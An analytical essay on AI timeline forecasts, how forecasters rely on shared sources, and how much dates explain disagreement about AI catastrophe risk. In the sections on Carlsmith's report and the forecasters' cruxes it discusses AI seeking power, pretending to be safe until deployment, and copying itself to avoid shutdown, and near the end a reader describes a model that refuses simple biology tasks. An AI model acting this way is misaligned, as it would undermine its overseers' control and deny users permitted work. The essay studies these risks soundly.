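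AI has no single time horizon, even within computing, and the longest horizons are for the work that is easiest to check. This problem is worse outside software. A commenter on Cotra's post quotes the question of why people still write their own emails if AI can do most tasks that take an hour. He cites the explanations that horizons differ between fields, that reliability matters, and that real jobs consist of tasks that are hard to separate.

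### Are long projects just many short ones?

Cotra thinks the measure may also understate what AI can do. A maths test with 10,000 easy questions might take a person 83 hours, but it is really 10,000 separate 30-second tasks. METR avoids tasks like this, and work that takes an hour usually can't be divided this way. Someone debugging a program, for example, has to keep the whole problem in mind, so giving each line to a different person wouldn't work.

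Longer projects are easier to divide. A team can split a month of programming into parts, and almost nobody does several years' work as a single task. If every long project is a collection of tasks lasting a week or two, AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the parts. The step from 80 hours to several years would then be much smaller than the number of doublings suggests.

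Cotra doubts this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole, and dividing six months of work precisely enough for workers without that sense might take two months. But AI can keep far more detailed records than any human team would tolerate. Her argument is plausible for software with a clear specification but weaker for research, where the result of one experiment often determines the next one.

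### Naam's evidence from real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that the trend describes performance on benchmarks, which is very different from performance in actual work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

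Part of the 33-fold gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this, but adjusting for it still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. The gap would matter less if it stayed constant, since a 33-fold difference is only five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. His claim about slower growth is therefore more important than his claim about the current level.

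OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports substantial progress on long research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's type of curve to those four numbers, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes.

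This calculation is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks used in the calculation. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some progress. Still, it suggests how Naam and the forecasters can both be partly right, since AI became much more likely to complete a long research task without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

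How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. An agent that often fails may still help a researcher a lot if the researcher can easily discard bad attempts. Replacing the researcher would require the 80% horizon, or one measured at a higher success rate, to grow as well.

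## Do the forecasts agree, and are they independent of one another?

The median dates given so far run from 2027 to 2098. Much of that range exists because forecasters are predicting different events, but some of the disagreement is real. Many of the forecasters also rely on each other or on the same few data sets, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be.

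The table lists the main forecasts by date. It includes one new forecast, from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), in which Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Who | Date of forecast | Event | Median or probability | Condition, if any | System implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 | – | Many copies of one model; digital; about human level |
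| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | – | Whatever satisfies Bostrom |
| Shulman | June 2023 | AI that can replace human researchers | About 50% by the mid-2030s | People build AGI at some point | Huge numbers of copies; digital first; human level, then beyond |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations | Nothing seriously disrupts science (tasks) | Any number of machines; digital and physical; above human level |
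| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | – | Any number; defined by its effects |
| Cotra | Spring 2026 | AI research parity | Early 2030 | – | AI research workforce; digital |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | AI research parity | Early 2031 | – | AI research workforce; digital |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 | It happens before 2100 | One commercial system; digital; high human level |
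| Alexander | 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | – | Digital; human level |
| Metaculus, weak question | 26 October 2026 | One system passes four tests | September 2027 | – | One system; digital; ordinary human level |
| Metaculus, strong question | 26 October 2026 | One system passes four harder tests | November 2030 | – | One system; digital, plus one robotic task |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | AI research workforce; digital; level of the best humans |

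### When the events differ, and when the forecasters do

One person can give dates a decade apart without contradiction if they are for different milestones. Alexander gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034. His median estimates for the wait after AGI are four years until AI obviously surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, ten years until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, and ten years until AI could achieve a century of technological progress in one year. His forecast could therefore be reported as the mid-2030s or the mid-2040s. Mowshowitz notes that people also use "timelines" for the time until humans can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead.

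Differences like these explain much of the variation among the dates in the table. The weak question's date of 2027 doesn't conflict with Ord's 2038, because a system could pass the question's tests without doubling the rate of scientific progress.

Other forecasts differ even when they are about similar events. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher, which is similar to Cotra's research parity and probably slightly harder to achieve, yet their date is about three years earlier than hers. The most obvious reason is that she gave her date before METR's November report on Anthropic and they gave theirs after it.

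The disagreement with the expert panel is much larger. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel's overall probability for a similar event doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. The panelists answered six months earlier and had to predict when their colleagues would agree, but neither difference plausibly explains a gap of three decades.

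A forecast that assumes no slowdown also has to be adjusted for the chance of one. Suppose a reader accepts a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes it past that date. The reader's overall probability should be 70% of 50%, or 35%.

### Superintelligence before general AI?

The Metaculus forecasts of 26 October 2026 look inconsistent. Adding the median gap of 28.1 months to the weak question's date puts superintelligence in early January 2030, but the strong question's median date for general AI, a less demanding milestone, is ten months later, in November 2030.

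Part of the problem is that medians don't generally add. Suppose the wait for weak AGI is equally likely to be one, two or nine years, and so is the gap that follows. Each median is two years, and together they add to four. But five of the nine equally likely combinations total ten years or more, so the median total is ten years.

The real forecasts have long tails of this kind. If we fit shifted lognormal curves to the published quartiles and assume that the date of weak AGI is independent of the gap, the median for superintelligence is around January 2032. That is more than a year after the strong question's median, so the contradiction disappears. If an earlier weak AGI always meant a shorter gap, the medians would add exactly, giving a median of January 2030. The best estimate is probably in between, since rapid progress would tend to bring both events forward.

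The three questions also had different groups of forecasters. Only about a fifth as many people forecast the gap as answered either of the other questions, and people who choose to forecast superintelligence may expect it sooner than most. The strong question's robotics test also pushes its date later. The three medians therefore don't show that any individual forecaster is inconsistent, but they also don't justify quoting January 2030 as the Metaculus date for superintelligence.

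### Who relies on whom

| Forecaster or model | What it takes from others |
|---|---|
| Cotra's model | Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation |
| Carlsmith | Cotra's model, Metaculus and an expert survey, for his first premise |
| Karnofsky | Cotra's figures for training and running a human-level system |
| Davidson's model | Shulman's argument about feedback; Cotra's way of estimating the training requirement |
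| 2022 tournament | Cotra's model, into which the superforecasters' inputs went |
| Kokotajlo | Cotra's spreadsheet, which he refilled with his own values; METR's data; colleagues' judgements |
| AI Futures Project | METR's time horizons and its report on Anthropic; Anthropic's staff surveys |
| Cotra in 2026 | METR's time horizons; she also works at METR |
| Alexander | METR's time horizons; the AI Futures Project's forecasts |

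Metaculus users can read all of these before they forecast, and the published median doesn't show how many of them did.

Cotra's work dominated the early forecasts. By 2021, Cotra, Karnofsky and Carlsmith had given similar dates, but Karnofsky and Carlsmith both used Cotra's model, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project notes that Epoch AI's later model, GATE, also sets the training requirement by Cotra's method. With median inputs, GATE gives AGI in 2034, a different date from Cotra's, but an error in comparing brains with computers would affect both models.

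Since then, METR has taken over much of that role. Naam notes that other famous charts of a coming AI takeoff often use METR's concept and data set. In April, when Kokotajlo brought forward his date for an automated coder, the first reason the AI Futures Project listed was its switch to METR's updated time horizons. A revision by one small organisation can therefore move several forecasts at once.

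Forecasters also rely on each other's judgments. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that coding uplift doubles every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had a subjective sense that the pace was slower, according to the AI Futures Project. Alexander mostly adopts the group's forecasts and sides with Lifland's later dates. Treating these four forecasters as independent would therefore count some of the same hunches more than once.

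Several methods can also depend on one source. In August, three extrapolations gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, but they only determine how capable an automated coder has to be, and all three rely on the same model to project when a company will reach that level. In November, Lifland and colleagues used six approaches, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. At least four of them start from METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, from figures Anthropic published, or from what people say about their own productivity.

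Because of Anthropic's redactions, these forecasters couldn't check METR's estimate themselves. Mowshowitz complains that many people changed their forecasts only when METR confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their pace. If he is right, several public revisions in November came from one piece of information that had been available for months.

Some evidence comes from outside this circle. The survey of AI researchers reached thousands of people with no obvious connection to it. Naam used workplace data from OpenAI and Google. The AI Futures Project itself extrapolated the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The group admits this is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology boom levelled off, but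 at least the starting figures don't come from a benchmark.

The more independent sources tend to give later dates. The connected forecasters may have talked each other into early dates, or they may follow the evidence more closely. The expert panel has repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which favours the second explanation in the case of software.

### Whom people defer to

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the community's beliefs about timelines might all come from the same ten or so people. If members treat one another's views as independent, the community becomes too confident.

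The post launched a survey, which 91 users of that forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022. It asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The organisers counted how often each person was named, then scored the answers again with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

The results were much the same both ways. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, with Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers well behind. The organisers also tried grouping people with closely related views, and put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster.

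So the worry about ten people was roughly right, although there was more variety further down the list than some readers had expected. The survey is limited because anyone could answer, nobody said how much weight they gave each name, and people may like to claim that they think for themselves. One forum user admitted that even views that felt like their own were heavily influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. The answers also predate ChatGPT, and a new survey would probably feature METR.

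### How much agreement is worth

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra sources:

**Effective number of independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Here n is the number of estimates and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five estimates count as five independent ones if ρ is 0, as one if ρ is 1, and as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, if ρ is 0.6.

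Suppose each forecaster's error in the predicted date has a standard deviation of ten years. Averaging five forecasts reduces this to about 4.5 years if the errors are independent, but only to 8.2 years if they have a correlation of 0.6. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

The 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the true correlation for AI forecasts until many more of them have resolved. The formula also assumes that the sources are equally accurate and get equal weight, but equal weighting is a poor way to treat a cluster of similar forecasts. Four forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent ones, so a fifth that is just as accurate but independent of them should get nearly as much weight as the other four together.

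Forecasts can agree without sharing an error, though. If METR's tasks are a good guide to real work, the forecasts that use them can be accurate however closely they are related. But if Naam is right that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, those forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

Double-counting has an even stronger effect on probabilities. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* mentions a rule for learning from someone else's forecast, which is to multiply your odds by theirs. Suppose you start at even odds that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, and five people each tell you 75%, or three to one. If they have separate evidence, the rule gives 243 to one, or more than 99%. If all five got their figure from the same report, it counts only once, and your odds are three to one.

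### Deferring without losing track

Most people still have good reason to defer, because they can't spend months building a model and their own quick guess would probably be worse than Lifland's or Cotra's considered one. Copied opinions can also be correct. Another commenter on the 2022 post recalls that in 2018, more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain milestone. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and the prediction originally came from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later.

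One argument against deferring to experts is that they disagree, so choosing whom to trust can amount to choosing a date. The AI Futures Project says there is nothing close to a consensus on when AGI will arrive, and that most experts don't seem to have thought much about the question. Alexander acknowledges that he prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's partly because he agrees with Lifland more often in conversation, and partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that limited computing power won't slow algorithmic progress.

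Adopting a date without its reasons also makes the date hard to revise. Somebody who took 2050 from Cotra in 2020 and ignored her model could not have known that faster algorithmic progress should change the date. Hearing the reasons helps, but people mostly pass on the arguments that convinced them. Borrowing a single input, as Kokotajlo did with the doubling time, seems safer than borrowing a date, because the rest of the reasoning can still be checked.

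*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people say how they reached their number. For example, someone might say that their median is 2030 after half an hour with Cotra's framework, or that they simply trust Cotra. People who have done their own analysis can give two figures, one from that analysis and one that also accounts for other people's views. Some forecasters publish a figure close to their own view so that others don't count borrowed opinions twice.

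The two figures are hard to keep separate, because other people's dates influence what a forecaster finds plausible in the first place. It also helps if forecasters name the data they used. Even if two people separately fit curves to METR's chart, a flaw in METR's tasks would undermine both analyses.

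## Does disagreement about dates explain disagreement about risk?

On the evidence so far, disagreement about dates does not explain most of the disagreement about risk. Some people who agree that powerful AI will probably arrive this century give chances of catastrophe that differ more than a hundredfold. They disagree mainly about what such AI would do and whether people could control it. Dates matter most to those who think extra time would make AI safer.

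### Carlsmith's estimate with an earlier date

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how a forecast of AI's arrival can be part of an estimate of risk. He estimates the probability of each of six premises assuming the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the six probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that makes plans becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
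| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

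Most of Carlsmith's doubts have little to do with when AI arrives. He expects it to be very hard to build AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need AI that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. Training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. An AI could pretend to be safe until deployment, but only if it cared about being deployed, and people would be looking for such deception.

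He also expects smaller accidents to warn people before AI does a trillion dollars of damage, though he doubts that every developer would be careful enough in response. Damage on that scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be far less severe than the disempowerment of humanity.

If somebody reads the newer forecasts and raises the probability of the first premise from 65% to 95%, changing nothing else, the total rises from about 5% to about 7.5%. Even certainty that such AI will be feasible by 2070 would give only 7.9%. Doubling the 40% for the difficulty of building safe AI would raise the original total more, to about 10%.

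A higher probability for the first premise can't by itself explain why Carlsmith raised his risk estimate to above 10% in 2022. He had probably become more pessimistic about some of the other premises too.

But the other premises may also depend on the date. Carlsmith is somewhat optimistic about building safe AI partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress". A reader who expects such AI around 2030 can't count on those 50 years. Suppose this reader also raises three probabilities: to 55% that safe AI is much harder to build, to 75% that AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and to 50% that the damage grows into disempowerment. With feasibility at 95%, the total is about 15%. These three increases are invented, but they show how an earlier date could triple the original estimate. Raising the first premise alone could increase it by only about half.

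### Can six premises give a reliable total?

Carlsmith warns that people struggle to imagine having already learned that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less closely connected than they are. For example, if AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, developers and governments would already have failed to prevent it, which should make us more pessimistic about whether they could stop the next failure. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and if so, each extra premise lowers the overall probability.

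Eli Lifland makes a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks the report should have examined what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since humanity may need many things to go right to get there. Examining how a catastrophe would happen instead makes it look as though many things have to go wrong first.

In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that leaving a claim whole can also hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He tried a version with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is only a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

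He also considers the product a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that don't fit all six premises. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for these cases.

The total is very unstable. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for all the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, not chance. It gives the example of a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. We might put our confidence in rolling a star at one in six, but the possibility of rolling one at four in six. Reporting both figures shows how much we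 don't know, which a single figure such as 5% or 7.5% hides.

### When an earlier date raises the total

Carlsmith's calculation puts every arrival before 2070 into one premise. A fuller version treats each year separately:

**Total risk = sum over all years of (chance that such AI first arrives in that year × chance of catastrophe if it arrives then)**

A forecast of AI's arrival supplies only the first factor. Whether an earlier forecast raises the total depends on the second.

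Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving in the 2030s, a 60% chance of arriving in the 2050s and a 10% chance of never arriving. She then swaps the 30% and the 60% because of new evidence.

| Chance of catastrophe if AI arrives | Total risk, later forecast | Total risk, earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in either decade | 9% | 9% |
| 20% in the 2030s, 5% in the 2050s | 9% | 13.5% |

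In the top row, the new evidence shifts the risk earlier but leaves the total at 9%. The risk from AI arriving in the 2030s doubles from 3% to 6%, which matters a great deal to anyone alive then. In the bottom row, the total rises by half, because two more decades of preparation would have made AI much safer.

The increase from 5% to 7.5% in Carlsmith's estimate is ambiguous in the same way. If the extra 30 percentage points of probability that AI becomes feasible had otherwise been assigned to the 2070s and 2080s, and AI would have been equally dangerous then, the same risk has moved to before his deadline. Carlsmith says that a later deadline would raise his numbers.

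Earlier arrival could be safer in some ways. He notes that an AI's power would depend partly on how much automated infrastructure it could control, and there will presumably be less of that in 2030 than in 2050. The speed of progress may also matter more than the date. Rapid improvement, whether in 2030 or 2060, leaves people less time than gradual improvement to learn from early failures, recall products and pass laws. Forecasts that rely on AI speeding up AI research often combine early dates with rapid improvement, so people can easily blame the date for a danger that comes from the speed.

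### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The best direct evidence on what drives disagreement about risk comes from an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. In the 2022 tournament, all of them had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The other 11 participants were concerned about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The Institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

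Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with somebody from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning events that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Everyone then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four.

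The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. Carlsmith's definition is broader, because it also includes cases where people survive in large numbers but lose all power to AI.

| | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
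|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, given that growth | 0.5% | 26% |

The two months of argument barely changed the sceptics' median forecast. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's main arguments well.

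The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would exist this century, so doubts about its arrival don't explain their low risk forecasts. Powerful AI was defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's final risk forecast by its probability of powerful AI gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, a gap of about 170 times. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

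They could still have expected it much later in the century, and the question about growth helps to test this. A year of growth above 15% before 2070 would be a strong sign that AI had transformed the economy early. The concerned group thought this far more likely than the sceptics did, so the groups did disagree about dates. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to assume such growth, the sceptics' median risk rose only to 0.5%, compared with 26% for the concerned group. Even if the groups had agreed on an early transformation, their estimates of risk would still have differed by a factor of about 50.

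Dates do seem to explain some of the remaining disagreement. Participants estimated when they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups came much closer when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics therefore thought AI could eventually do enormous harm, but much later than the concerned group expected.

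The sceptics and the concerned participants disagree about dates, but mostly about a different date from the ones that Cotra or Metaculus users forecast. A person can expect AI to outperform people at almost all cognitive work by 2100 and still expect people to be in charge in 2400. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be very hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that people would probably learn to control AI. They also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants often started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has tended to harm other species.

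### What would change their minds

The cruxes also suggest that better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't settle the argument. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance and would raise its forecast from about 23% to 25%.

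The Institute calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The effect is small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding so unlikely, and partly because even a tenfold increase in their estimate would bring it to only 1%. Several cruxes together might narrow the gap more, but nobody asked the participants to forecast combinations.

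Ordinary signs of progress were even less informative. Both groups thought AI would probably reach a coding milestone by 2030, and the median sceptic would forecast the same risk whether or not it did. Learning whether American economic growth would average more than 4% a year between 2023 and 2030 wouldn't change the median forecast in either group.

Each side would pay more attention to people it trusted. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if respected safety researchers changed their minds, and would be 32% if they didn't. The sceptics would put the risk at 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their views, and at 0.02% if they didn't. Perhaps these peers would only change their minds after seeing important new evidence, but these differences also mean that people defer to others about risk, much as they do about timelines.

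The study was small, and the Institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly. It shows that two groups can agree about whether powerful AI is coming and still disagree widely about the danger. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement about risk among people in general comes from disagreement about dates. The forecasts are also more than three years old.

### What AI safety leaders expect

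A more recent survey tests the connection between dates and risk within a group that is already worried. In February 2026, 59 of the attendees at a meeting of people who work on existential risk gave their forecasts beforehand. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with an average of 34% and a range of 5% to 95%.

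For this survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not it was actually used that way. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Several said that including physical jobs had pushed their dates later.

People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With so few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from nearly −0.5 to about zero, so dates might account for as much as a quarter of the variation or almost none.

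The sample also limits what we can learn from the correlation. Half of the respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and none gave a date after 2045. In a group that also included people who expect AGI in 2100, dates might explain more of the disagreement about risk. A commenter on the survey points out that those people are unlikely to become AI safety leaders, and another complains that the organisers invited people who mostly shared one set of views. But the narrow range of dates makes the wide range of risk estimates more striking, since the middle half of respondents were within about five years of one another on AGI while their risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%.

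Some of that spread comes from the wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

Dates were more clearly connected to priorities. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. It makes sense that the date would affect what people want to do now more than it affects their estimate of the danger over the century.

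### Does the danger depend on the date?

People who think dates are decisive care most about how much preparation is possible before AI arrives. Carlsmith's remark about 50 years of progress is one version of this view. The sceptics in the Institute's project gave another when they argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. On this view, the chance of catastrophe is high if AI arrives in 2028 and falls with each decade of research, new laws and experience with weaker systems.

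The argument that more time would reduce the risk is weakest in assuming that people will use that time well. Some of the concerned participants said that many capable researchers had already worked on AI safety and made very little progress, and that companies had strong incentives to keep developing AI regardless. If they are right, AI might become more powerful over an extra decade without much improvement in ways to control it.

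Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the date hardly affects the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence will kill everyone if anybody builds it with anything like today's methods. In the formula, the chance of catastrophe is then close to 100% for any arrival year until those methods change, so an earlier date only brings the disaster forward. They still value time because governments could use it to stop the development of superintelligence, but they don't think waiting helps by itself.

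This certainty comes from their view of how AI would behave, a view that other people who expect AI soon don't have to share. In his 2023 interviews with Patel, Shulman gave AGI about an even chance of arriving by the mid-2030s. He treated an AI takeover as a serious danger but thought it less likely than not. Metaculus users also expect AGI early, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI is 1%.

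In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. That would give people time to keep control and fix problems as they appeared. If so, an early date for a new AI capability is weak evidence of when it will have large effects, and the risk could stay low even if the forecasters are right about the capability.

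The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have adopted language models very quickly, including doctors and lawyers who didn't wait for their institutions to reorganise. In its own scenario, AI also doesn't need to spread through the economy first. AI could speed up AI research inside a single company, and the rest of the world might not see the results until the systems were far more capable than people.

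The second point is the stronger one. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories is good evidence about jobs, but poor evidence about what happens in a laboratory eager to use its own product. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best if laboratories also run into bottlenecks, such as experiments that take time or knowledge that AI can get only from the outside world. The same bottlenecks could stop Shulman's doublings from getting shorter.

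The two sides later found that they agreed on more than this exchange suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. The date when AI of that kind arrives therefore matters to Narayanan and Kapoor, much more than the date of another high benchmark score.

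## How can the claim be stated so that it can be checked?

The claim "There will soon be vast numbers of AIs smarter than humans" can hardly be proved wrong, because whoever made it can always pick a later date or a stricter meaning of "smarter". A checkable version has to specify seven things.

- The tasks, and the people who set the standard. An AI might beat the average applicant for a job and still lose to everyone the employer would actually hire.
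- Reliability and cost. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, passes on METR's rule of thumb for tasks at a model's 50% time horizon: the model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Extra attempts help only with the middle third.
- The amount, either as running copies or as the number of professionals it would take to do the same work. The number of professionals is more informative, since a thousand weak copies may do one person's job.
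- The date. "Early 2027" could end in April or in June.
- The probability. "Could" is compatible with 5% and with 80%.
- The conditions, such as no binding halt to AI development.
- The judge, who needs access to the evidence.

### Wordings that work and wordings that don't

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). It is hard to think of an observation that would count against this claim. He also described an extreme scenario in which American GDP reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. This is easier to check, but it becomes a forecast only when someone gives it a probability. The wording should also specify whether the GDP figure is adjusted for inflation.

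Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that such AI is likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to capability, continue for "only a year or two longer". If 2028 ends without it, he could say that he was wrong or that the laws had stopped holding. To rule out the second answer, he would have to specify in advance how to tell whether the laws had held.

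Anthropic's earlier statements also varied in confidence. Ryan Greenblatt compared them in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). In a March 2025 post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to an essay by Amodei. In that essay, Amodei had written only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the advice itself, Anthropic wrote "could", but also wrote that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt thinks implies a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029. A commenter on Greenblatt's article guessed that the prediction had become an outdated company position that nobody had officially withdrawn.

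A precise number doesn't help much if it measures the wrong thing. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt objects that the share of code is a poor measure of how useful AI is. That autumn, AI was probably writing most of the code added to Anthropic's software, yet the company's staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

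Scott Alexander's definition of AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is much better, because it specifies the kind of work and the share of jobs. People can still disagree about whether a model meets it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that Anthropic's Fable model already did. Another replied that Fable refuses even simple biology tasks and gets stuck in loops when it writes code. The definition would have to specify whether an AI that refuses a job counts as able to do it, and how often it may fail.

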